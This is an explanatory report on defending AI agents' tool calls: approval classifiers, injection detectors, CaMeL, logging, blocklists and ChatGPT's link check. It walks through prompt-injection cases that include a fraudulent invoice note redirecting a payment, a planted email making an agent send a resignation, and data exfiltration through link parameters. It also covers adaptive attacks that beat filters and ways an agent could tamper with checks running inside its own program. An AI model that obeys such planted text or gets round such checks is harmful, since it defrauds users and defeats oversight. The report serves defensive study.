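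The reviewer approved 99.1% of a larger sample of real requests, so at most 0.9% were false alarms. In synthetic tests, it stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The injection figure falls to 90.2% if the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues thought many of the additional actions it missed were too minor to block. Testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands.

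OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation states that the reviewer also handles calls to MCP tools that need approval because of their annotations or the user's settings. If the annotations determine whether a call needs approval, a mislabelled write may escape review. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer receives the results of earlier calls, which give it more evidence but also expose it to any text planted in them. A user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

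Alibaba's programming assistant Qwen Code closely follows Anthropic's two-stage design but treats third-party servers differently. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, the classifier receives only the name of an MCP tool, not its arguments, unless the tool has opted in to sharing them. This keeps passwords and long documents away from the classifier, but it also means the classifier blocks most MCP calls because it can't assess them. The documented remedy is to add an allow rule for a trusted tool, which bypasses the classifier completely. A tool like `pay_invoice` would therefore probably be either blocked or allowed to run unchecked.

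| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier receive earlier results? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it receive an MCP tool's arguments? | Yes | Yes | Only if the tool opts in |
| What happens after repeated blocks? | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Asks the user about the next call after 3 in a row |
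| What happens without a verdict? | Denies the action | Reports a timeout, separately from a denial | Blocks the action, and asks the user about the next call after 2 failures in a row |

The limits on repeated blocks improve security as well as convenience. If a classifier catches a harmful call 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, a model that tries three times has a 27% chance of getting the call through (1 − 0.9³). Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but when a classifier gives inconsistent verdicts on the same call, retrying makes the call more likely to get through.

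### When ChatGPT blocked harmless calls

In 2026, ChatGPT's own check on outgoing tool calls apparently began blocking harmless ones. The evidence comes from developers' posts on OpenAI's forum, which describe what they observed from outside but don't establish the cause.

In *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, a developer describes a search for one-way flights from Frankfurt or Düsseldorf to Ibiza or Palma for one adult. The tool was annotated as read-only and could not book or change anything. ChatGPT returned the message "This tool call was blocked by OpenAI's safety checks", followed by a request to double-check what was being sent. The trace showed no time spent on an external call, and the developer's server logged no request. The same search worked through another client. Renaming the fields and searching by region did not help.

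Several others soon wrote in the thread that their apps had worked the day before, and two had apps that had been running for months. One found that tools without parameters always worked but those with parameters failed unpredictably, and that one block left the whole chat window "effectively poisoned". Another got a call through by switching to a slower reasoning model.

*Intermittent ChatGPT MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks* describes a developer's search for a pattern by repeating one call. ChatGPT blocked a request to read `/STARTUP_FILE.md` twice, later allowed it twice, then blocked it twice more. It always allowed requests to read a file with the same content at `/safe/startup.md`. This suggested that the name triggered the block, but in a later test ChatGPT allowed every request for the original file. Nine other file names, chosen to test capitals, hyphens and underscores,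 did not reproduce the block. The developer suspected some temporary state on OpenAI's side and suggested waiting a few seconds and retrying once.

The reply on OpenAI's behalf was "we're aware of the issues and are working to tune things." It included neither the cause nor the number of affected calls. Developers asked for a status page and for a stable error code that would distinguish a safety block from a fault in their own server. Without such a code, a developer has to infer a block from a missing log entry.

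One developer reported that listing all of an app's tools as non-destructive helped. If that is true, the false alarms gave honest developers a reason to mislabel their tools, and other safeguards depend on those labels. Another developer asked OpenAI to make the filter optional.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

When harmful calls are rare, most of a classifier's alarms are false, as with scanners for poisoned tools. Suppose a host handles 1,000,000 calls, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would raise 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. These figures are invented, but the error rates are close to the better published ones.

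- Harmful calls blocked: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Harmless calls blocked: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of blocks that are correct: 90 ÷ (90 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

The classifier interrupts about 55 harmless calls for every harmful one it stops. Even if it caught all 100 harmful calls, the share of correct blocks would rise only to 2.0%. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 11,000.

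The other way to improve the ratio is to send fewer harmless calls to the classifier. If a host could set aside 900,000 obviously safe calls and review the remaining 100,000, the same classifier would make about 500 false alarms, and 15% of its blocks would be correct. Claude Code sets calls aside with its automatic approvals, and Codex does so with its sandbox. The calculation assumes that none of the 100 harmful calls are set aside, but Ji and colleagues found risky file edits that never reached the classifier.

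Screening that often blocks calls wrongly can be tolerable if each mistake does little harm. In Claude Code, a wrong block usually leads to one retry, because the assistant looks for another approach. A flight-search app with a single search tool has no other approach, so a wrong block makes the app look broken to the user.

### Fixed rules on tools and arguments

A host could write its restrictions into the model's instructions instead of enforcing them in code. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested how well that works using 200 tasks, each designed to tempt an assistant into choosing a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer messages an assistant with an analytics role, telling it to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund.

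Uppala ran each task under three conditions. In the first, the model could see all the tools and received no guidance. In the second, its instructions listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy (a program between the assistant and the tool servers) removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

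| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros were inevitable because a model can't choose a tool from a list that doesn't include it. The proxy also checks the tool's name again when a call arrives, in case planted text has supplied the name of a hidden tool. Preparing a typical tool list took about 1.5 milliseconds.

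The middle column probably overstates the danger, because Uppala required the models to call some tool in every task, so they couldn't refuse. In a separate test, the models were free to make no call, and the permitted tools could not satisfy any of the 100 requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases with either the written list or the proxy. Llama 3.1 8B made no call in only 13% of cases with the written list and 29% with the proxy. The models are also small, and newer ones may follow such a list more faithfully. Even so, an administrator who needs a guarantee has a good reason to prefer the proxy, which doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions.

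When an assistant needs a tool for legitimate work, administrators can limit how it uses the tool instead of removing it. OpenAI's Parameter Constraints let ChatGPT Enterprise administrators restrict what the model may put into a tool's arguments. In OpenAI's example, an email tool's `to:` field accepts only addresses in an approved domain, so a planted instruction to forward a document to an outsider would fail even if the model followed it. Administrators can also restrict file sharing this way, or limit an email search to messages from approved senders.

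OpenAI's third example restricts a GitHub tool with the pattern `^openai\/.*`, which matches any repository name that begins with `openai/`. The `^` ties the match to the start of the name. Without it, a repository under `not-openai/` could also pass, because its name contains `openai/`.

The model can take a constraint into account before it writes the call. If a rule forbids emailing people outside the company and the user asks to do so, ChatGPT can explain the limit and help rephrase the request. This explanation is much clearer than the message developers received in the false-positive episode, and ChatGPT can give it because a refusal based on a rule has a definite reason.

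A rule can check only the conditions its author wrote down. A rule that allows email only to approved addresses lets the assistant send the whole payroll to the wrong colleague, and it blocks a harmless reply to a customer whose address isn't approved. The author has to predict which values will be safe, but in many jobs the right value depends on the request.

Rules and classifiers can work together. Claude Code and Qwen Code both apply the user's fixed deny rules first, and Qwen Code's guidance is to put any command that must never run in such a rule. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a more elaborate combination, in a gateway built into the core of an experimental operating system. Fixed checks cover each call's format, the assistant's trust level and rate of use, and known attack phrases. A language model then judges the call's meaning by weighing "Safe" against "Dangerous" as its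 answer. Finally, the gateway applies 12 policy rules. If the model is unavailable, the gateway refuses every call.

Son measured the language model's contribution by removing it from the gateway. On 101 test prompts, the gateway's F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous calls caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.789 to 0.357. The rules missed too much on their own, but they took only about 11 millionths of a second per call, compared with about a third of a second for the model, which is a good reason to run most of the rules first. More than a third of the test prompts were dangerous, so the share of correct alarms would be far lower in normal use, where dangerous prompts are rarer.

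Son built the gateway into the operating system because an assistant can interfere with a check that runs inside its own program. It could skip the check, replace it with a function that approves everything, or change the verdict afterwards. Moving the check prevents this, but only where the gateway covers every path to a protected resource. Son lists six paths that still bypass it.

### Screening the payment on invoice 1042

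OpenAI doesn't disclose what ChatGPT's classifier receives, but the published designs suggest how it might treat the bookkeeper's `pay_invoice` call with the account number ending in 9032.

A classifier like Anthropic's would receive the bookkeeper's request and the proposed call, but not the invoice. Because the bookkeeper never mentioned an account number, a correct payment to the account ending in 4471 would look no better supported than the fraudulent one. Anthropic's example suggests that the classifier might block both. In that example, a user asked Claude to cancel "my job" and Claude picked the job with the closest name. The classifier is meant to block that call because the user hadn't identified the job. Applying the same rule to the bookkeeper would stop the theft, but also most legitimate payments.

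A classifier like the one in Codex would also receive the invoice. It might detect that the account number comes from a free-text note and differs from the one used for earlier payments, if those appear in the conversation. But the attacker wrote the note and can give a plausible reason for the new account, such as a change of bank. Suppliers do change banks, so the classifier has to assess the call without being able to check the explanation.

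A constraint on the `account` argument is more reliable here. An administrator could list the accounts of the firm's known suppliers, and the host would refuse the one ending in 9032 regardless of the note's contents. OpenAI's examples don't include bank accounts, but Parameter Constraints work with custom MCP servers. A list of permitted accounts is also the same kind of restriction as a list of permitted recipients. A small firm might not have the Enterprise plan, and the invoicing service would then have to enforce the list.

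When a supplier really does change banks, payments to it will fail until the administrator adds the new account to the list. A fraudster could send the forged bank details to the administrator instead of planting them in an invoice, so whoever updates the list should confirm the change by phoning a number the firm already has.

A simple list of permitted accounts also doesn't record which account belongs to which supplier. If the model mixed up two suppliers and sent the money for invoice 1042 to the wrong account on the list, the rule would allow it. It would also allow the model to pay the same invoice twice, or to pay one that the firm is disputing. A limit on the amount wouldn't catch these mistakes, because £1,850 may be a normal payment for this firm. To catch them, the host would have to compare the call with the firm's records, or ask someone who knows those records.

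## Screening what the server returns

The bookkeeper's first call, to `list_invoices`, is harmless, so a check on outgoing calls should let it through. The reply is dangerous because the planted note in it can influence every call the model writes after reading it.

Checking the server's reply before the model reads it can keep a malicious note in the reply from influencing the next call. The check can't undo a payment or recover private data that has already reached the server. It also won't help much if a malicious operator returns a false confirmation, because "payment completed" contains no suspicious text.

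### How well detectors recognize planted text

The check that needs the fewest resources is a detector, a small classifier that scores each result by how much it resembles a prompt injection. The host acts on any score above a chosen threshold. Developers can add a detector without changing the model, which is partly why so many exist.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the kind of results an assistant receives. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for the tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, first with clean data and then with data containing planted attacks. The replays used no language model, so every result from the clean data was certain to be harmless.

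At their default settings, the detectors varied widely in how many harmless results they flagged. In AgentDojo, Horizon-Labs flagged none, while JasperLS flagged 78.5%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1%, which would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks, because one flag can stop a whole task. Another detector, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

Liu then adjusted each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless results, and measured how many attacks it caught. The last column of the table covers BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

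| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A company that picked a detector by its BIPIA score would choose PIGuard, which missed almost every attack in AgentDojo. Liu attributes this gap to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't, so training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect it in an unfamiliar setting. The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu's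 search found none of the test attacks in that data.

Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, an assistant that reads seven results during a task has about a 7% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁷), if the errors are independent. The 1% setting also overstates the detectors' performance, because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless results as the test.

Liu also tested two general-purpose language models as judges, giving them the user's request along with the tool's result. They caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the two assistant benchmarks, fewer than the best detectors, and screening each result this way needed a much larger model. PIGuard caught 93% of the injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless-looking task, but nothing else Liu tested caught more than 39% of them.

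### What to do with a suspicious result

Once a detector flags a result, the host can drop it, cut out the suspect part, or stop and ask the user.

Dropping the whole result is simple, but it also discards any useful information in it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 open-ended tasks in which some third-party instructions are useful, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. With GPT-4o as the assistant, Prompt Guard 2 did not reduce task completion when there was no attack. Under attack, the assistant completed only 20.8% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% with no defence, because the host dropped information it needed along with the planted text. PIGuard and ProtectAI flagged so many helpful instructions that, even without an attack, the assistant completed only 10% of the tasks with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI.

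Dropping the whole reply from `list_invoices` because of one note would leave the bookkeeper without any of the invoices. Any supplier could then hold up the firm's payments by putting suspicious text on a bill.

Removing only the suspect text keeps the rest of the result usable. Li and colleagues describe PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete planted instructions. But this method makes mistakes harder to notice. If the filter deletes a genuine notice that a supplier has changed banks, the payment goes to the old account and the bookkeeper doesn't know why.

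When screening flags a possible injection, the assistant can stop and let the user decide what to do. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an attack that OpenAI found while testing ChatGPT's browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office message, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. After a security update, the agent detected the injection and asked the user how to proceed. Asking works well if alarms are rare, but with a detector like ProtectAI v2, the user would have to answer a question in most tasks.

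Other methods keep all the information in the untrusted text and don't use detection. *Spotlighting* puts special marks around the text so that the model can recognize it as data, and *prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the text. With either method, the model may still follow instructions in the text.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

All the figures so far come from fixed attacks, written in advance and used unchanged against every defence. A real attacker can try something else when the first attempt fails.

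Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *AutoDojo*. A language model rewrote the planted text over six rounds, receiving only the attack's success rate after each round. It had general knowledge of the kinds of defence in use, but no access to the assistant or the particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a search program adapted attacks to spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and human testers attacked the same defences. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

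| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter (removes suspect text) | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% | *The Attacker Moves Second* |
| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% | *The Attacker Moves Second* |

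The two sources used different attackers, so their rows aren't directly comparable. But in every row, the fixed test made the defence look much better than it was.

Different thresholds probably explain the gap between PIGuard's 0.0% and Liu's finding that it missed nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. At its default setting, PIGuard stops many attacks because it flags so much, whereas Liu allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless results. Consistent with this heavy flagging, Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

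The figures from Ma and colleagues in the table are for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is fairly easy to trick. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so a low score on that model is almost no evidence that a defence works.

Vague requests are riskier here too. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified everything, and 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to the content, for example by asking the assistant to do everything on an online to-do list. "Pay whatever is due this week" falls between these cases because it names the action but leaves the amounts and accounts to the invoices. The note can therefore resemble an ordinary payment detail instead of an instruction, and a filter trained to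 spot commands is unlikely to flag it.

### OpenAI's argument against relying on filters

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that filters usually miss fully developed attacks. Early injections were often blunt commands, but the most effective ones now resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people.

OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, with a few ordinary tasks for the recipient. Further down, it says the recipient's assistant is authorized to collect an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process.

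The wording of such an email does not prove that it is malicious, because a real human-resources department might send something similar. Whether the email is genuine depends on who sent it, whether the meeting it mentions took place, and whether the compliance system exists. OpenAI argues that catching the attack becomes as difficult for a filter as detecting a lie, "and often without necessary context".

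The company therefore recommends limiting the damage a deceived assistant can do. It compares the assistant to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so a separate system caps the refunds. In ChatGPT, these limits include checks on data sent to third parties, such as Safe Url, which covers information sent through links.

OpenAI gives no catch rates for the filters it criticizes, and one email that worked half the time is weak evidence for a claim about filters in general. But the results from Ma and colleagues also support that claim, especially for vague requests. The invoice note poses the same problem for these filters as for the classifiers that screen outgoing calls.

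The Decoder objects to an earlier version of the comparison between prompt injection and fraud. It argues that people fall for scams through inattention or misplaced trust, and training can help them. Prompt injection instead exploits a technical flaw, because language models can't reliably separate the user's instructions from other text, and The Decoder says OpenAI is responsible for fixing it. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't show that filters are reliable. If the assistant's model has this flaw and the filter is also a model, there is even more reason to limit what either can authorize.

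### Why keep a detector at all

A detector can still reduce the number of successful attacks. In tests by Ma and colleagues, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. PIGuard roughly halved that rate, and ProtectAI cut it by more than two-thirds. Some of the reduction probably came from the assistant completing fewer tasks of any kind, but Liu's results suggest that newer detectors can avoid much of this loss. Horizon-Labs caught most of the fixed attacks and raised almost no false alarms.

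Many attackers will also have less feedback than the one in *AutoDojo*. Someone who plants the same text in thousands of invoices may never tailor it to a particular defence, and a detector can stop many of these attacks with little computation. Its alarms are useful even when the host doesn't block anything, because investigators can examine a server whose flagged results suddenly increase.

Liu advises testing a detector on the assistant's own tool results, counting the tasks it would block, and combining it with defences that don't depend on recognizing an attack. A host that does this can set the threshold high enough to avoid blocking ordinary work, and accept that some attacks will get through.

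### CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models and doesn't need to recognize injections. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program that determines which tools to call, but it never reads what the tools return. The quarantined model extracts information from the returned text but can't call tools. A separate software interpreter runs the program.

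For the bookkeeper's request, the program might look like this in simplified form:

```python
for invoice in list_invoices():
    if due_this_week(invoice):
        details = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", invoice)
        pay_invoice(invoice.number, details.amount, details.account)
```

The privileged model writes this program before any model has read the note, so the note can't add a step that emails the firm's records to a stranger. But the note can still affect the values the program uses. If the quarantined model treats the note as true, `details.account` will contain the account ending in 9032, and the program will pay that account.

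CaMeL's second protection covers this kind of attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an example of an attack the policies are meant to block, in which planted text changes a recipient's address. In the bookkeeper's case, a policy could refuse any account number that doesn't come from the firm's own supplier records. Somebody has to write that policy. Without it, CaMeL protects the sequence of calls but not which account gets paid.

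CaMeL also makes the assistant less capable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in CaMeL's original evaluation, an assistant using it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. No attack within CaMeL's scope succeeded, but the defended assistant used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

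*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one assistant delegates work to several specialized ones. Across five models, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one assistant put untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a request from its user. An extended version of CaMeL that sends such text through a separate channel stopped every attack.

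The strongest models, however, resisted almost all the attacks without CaMeL or any other defence. The attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered those two models' completion rates by an average of 13.4 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers in a large public competition had some success against every leading model. They also ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results measure only the protection of the program.

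CaMeL's biggest limitation is that the privileged model has to plan before it knows what the tools will return. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of their open-ended tasks, where the right next step depends on an earlier result. Its attack success rate was also zero, but that means little when it completed no tasks. CaMeL would handle a request like "Deal with anything urgent in my inbox" badly, but it suits "Pay whatever is due" fairly well because the same steps apply to every invoice.

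Narisetty and colleagues warn that designs like CaMeL have mostly been tested on fixed attacks, the same kind of testing that made filters look strong. Later evidence is encouraging but limited. In adaptive tests of ten defences, Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of Progent, which restricts an assistant's tool calls with fixed rules. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used only one weak model and one style of attack.

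Developers can also separate tasks by hand. OpenAI's guide to connecting models to MCP servers gives the example of comparing a company's public announcement with private customer records. It recommends gathering the public facts in a request that has only web search, then passing them to a second request that can search only the internal records. A planted instruction might survive the transfer, but the second request has no tool for sending the records out.

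### Online and offline moderation

Online moderation usually means screening that can block a call or withhold its result. Offline moderation happens too late to do either, but it has more time and can compare the records of many calls. For example, fifty firms suddenly sending money to the same new account would look suspicious, even if each payment looked normal.

OpenAI doesn't reveal in its whitepaper how quickly its own offline checks work. It does describe the logs that business customers can export to run their own checks. ChatGPT records the request to an app and the app's response as separate events, with these main fields:

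| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `timestamp`, `actor` | When the event happened and which user was involved |
| `app_id`, `app_name`, `app_type` | Which app ChatGPT called, and whether it runs on an MCP server |
| `conversation_id` | The conversation that led to the call, if there was one |
| `log_type` | Whether the event is a request or a response |
| `input` | What ChatGPT sent to the app |
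| `output` | The items the app returned, in a standardized form |

OpenAI aims to have 99% of events in a log file within 30 minutes. It keeps the files for 30 days and can't supply logs from before the customer started collecting them, so an organization that wants a longer history has to download the files regularly. Developers who use OpenAI's API can also get 30 days of records covering the data sent to MCP servers if they have storage switched on.

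In the bookkeeper's case, the `input` field of the payment request would show the account ending in 9032. Somebody could compare it with earlier payments to the same supplier and report the discrepancy, perhaps within the hour. Finding the cause might take longer, because the `output` field in OpenAI's sample log contains only the title and address of each document. An investigator may need the exported conversation or the original invoice to find the note.

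OpenAI can immediately disable an app it suspects is malicious, using what the whitepaper calls a "kill switch". It can also withdraw any extra network access it has granted, remove the app from its directories, block future calls and notify the administrators of affected organizations. Developers who find a malicious server can report it to OpenAI's security team.

These measures fit a server like the fake Postmark one, whose operator was the attacker. The operator of the bookkeeper's invoicing server is honest, and switching the server off over a note on one supplier's invoice would stop payments at every firm that uses it. The operator is better placed to fix the problem, by deleting the note and investigating the account that submitted it. But OpenAI or one of its customers would first have to trace the payment back to the note and tell the operator.

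## Blocking malicious domains and unverified links

A host can also screen requests by destination, regardless of their contents. Three kinds of address matter in the bookkeeper's case. ChatGPT sends every tool call to the invoicing server's own address, its *endpoint*. The invoices the server returns may contain links that the assistant might open, such as one to a supplier's payment page. If the server supplies a widget to display the invoices, the widget may fetch images or data from other addresses.

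OpenAI lists "blocking of known malicious domains" among its safeguards. It doesn't say which domain lists it uses, how often it updates them, or which addresses it checks, so the evidence on how well such blocking works comes from other products.

### How a blocklist works

A blocklist is a list of addresses that somebody has judged dangerous. Security companies and volunteers compile blocklists from automated scans, user reports and their own investigations. Google's Safe Browsing, which supplies the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, is a well-documented example.

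Google's *Local List Mode* describes how an application can keep the list on its own machine, storing only the first part of a hash of each dangerous address. To check `https://mcp.invoices.example/api`, the application hashes the full address and shorter forms, such as `invoices.example/`, so one entry can cover a single page or a whole domain. If nothing matches, the application goes ahead without contacting Google. If there is a match, it queries Google's server to confirm, because two addresses can share the first part of a hash.

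A stored list is always a little out of date. Google's *Real Time Mode* describes an alternative in which the application also stores a list of sites that are probably harmless and immediately checks any address not on it with Google's server. This shortens the delay between Google listing a harmful site and the application blocking it, but someone still has to find the site first.

### How much blocklists miss

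In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) ran their scam detector on newly certified domains for four weeks in October 2026 and confirmed 4,042 scam websites by hand. They visited each site with four common protection tools as soon as they found it, and kept checking for seven days.

| Tool | All scams, at first | All scams, within seven days | Password-stealing sites, at first | Other scams, at first |
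|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 7.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 9.7% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% |

Together, the four tools initially caught only 27.5% of the sites. The seven-day figures may overstate the tools' usual performance, because Kaur and colleagues immediately reported every site to all four companies. Safe Browsing took a median of about 30 hours to flag the sites impersonating banks that it caught later, 32 hours for fake invoices and supplier bills, and 142 hours for home-improvement scams.

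These were websites built to fool people, and nobody has published a similar test for malicious tool servers. Blocklists may well do worse against malicious tool servers, because a tool server doesn't need a public web page that a scanner could examine.

The choice of blocklist matters because lists differ widely in how quickly they add domains and which ones they catch. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured how long other phishing lists took to add domains that the Anti-Phishing Working Group had already listed. The median was 64 days for one list and 931 days for another. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared blocklists against a week of real lookups from a research network, and two of the lists matched none of the same domains.

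A new domain is hard to catch because it has no history. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, examined 1.52 million domains that at least five security scanners had flagged. Among those that attackers had registered themselves, the median age at first detection was 60 days, and scanners detected only 7.4% within a day of registration. Some of these domains may have sat unused for weeks, so their age at detection doesn't show how long they were doing harm.

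If a host blocked every domain less than 60 days old, most of the blocked sites would be harmless. According to Interisle's *Press Room*, malicious buyers registered at least 10% of new generic domains in 2025, and perhaps nearly 20%.

Compromised domains pose the opposite problem because they have a good history. Mashood and Nabeel classed 10.7% of their domains as compromised, relying mostly on a rough test of whether a domain was at least three years old when scanners first flagged it. *MANTIS* (2025), which describes a detector for new malicious domains, explains that a hijacked site keeps the features and respectable neighbours of a legitimate one. If an attacker took over the honest invoicing server, its address would look as trustworthy as before.

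Attackers who use ordinary cloud hosting have a reputable address from the start. In Mashood and Nabeel's data, 587,784 of the attacker-registered domains used Cloudflare's network and 218,808 used Amazon's. Blocking those networks would also block a large part of the web. In *Phishing Landscape 2026*, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) write that phishers like free hosting accounts because companies trust the providers' base domains, such as `pages.dev` and `windows.net`. Attackers can host malicious tool servers on the same kind of account.

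### Allowlists and domain restrictions

With an allowlist, the host refuses every address that nobody has approved, so it can block a new malicious domain before anyone has identified it as malicious. But approving `windows.net` as a whole would allow addresses controlled by anyone with an account there.

ChatGPT's Domain Restriction lets Enterprise and Edu administrators limit an app's external calls to approved domains. It works with Slack, GitHub and ten Microsoft and Google apps, including Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive. It doesn't support custom MCP servers, so an administrator couldn't use it for the bookkeeper's invoicing server.

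OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as one of two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough for links. A link can start on a trusted domain and immediately forward the visitor somewhere else. The security company Tenable (2025) had used this trick against ChatGPT. Bing's search results use `bing.com` links that forward to the sites found, and an earlier ChatGPT link check, `url_safe`, accepted those links. The researchers used them to load images from their own site in the chat.

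The other reason is that people visit far more sites than any list contains, so a strict list produces constant warnings. Users may learn to click through them without reading.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's link check relies on source-and-sink analysis, an idea from conventional security engineering. As OpenAI uses the terms, a *source* is a way for an attacker to influence the model, and a *sink* is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attack needs both. In the bookkeeper's case, the free-text field on an invoice is a source. The sinks include `pay_invoice` and anything that sends information out, such as opening a link.

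A defender who can't block every source of untrusted content can still check the points where data leaves the system. Such a check can ignore the attacker's wording and control only what data is sent out.

### OpenAI's link check, step by step

Opening a link is a sink because a URL can carry data as well as a destination. Suppose the note on the invoice tells the assistant to load the supplier's logo and to add the user's email address "for verification". The model might then request this address, in which `%40` stands for the @ sign:

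`https://logos.example/logo.png?ref=j.ortiz%40smallfirm.example`

The server at `logos.example` records each URL that visitors request, so the email address is in its log as soon as the request arrives, whether or not the server sends back a real logo. The bookkeeper might notice a missing picture, or nothing at all.

OpenAI described its defence in January 2026:

1. A crawler explores the public web and records the URLs it finds, as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
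2. When the assistant is about to fetch a URL automatically, ChatGPT compares the URL with that record.
3. If the URL matches one in the record, the assistant can load it.
4. If it doesn't, ChatGPT either tells the assistant to try a different website or warns the user that the link isn't verified and may include information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

The crawler may have recorded `https://logos.example/logo.png`, but it's very unlikely to have found the version with the bookkeeper's email address, because no public page links to it. ChatGPT would therefore stop the automatic request, even if no blocklist included `logos.example`. Redirects also become less useful to the attacker, because a URL that was public before the conversation can't contain a secret from it, wherever the URL redirects.

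OpenAI's March 2026 article calls the mechanism Safe Url and describes it as detecting when information from the conversation would reach a third party. OpenAI says it also covers navigation and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. Checking whether a URL is publicly recorded is an indirect way to detect such leaks, since a URL can be new without containing anything private. A payment link that a supplier creates for one invoice will never be in a public index, so the bookkeeper could get a warning for a legitimate link.

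### How data can still leak through links

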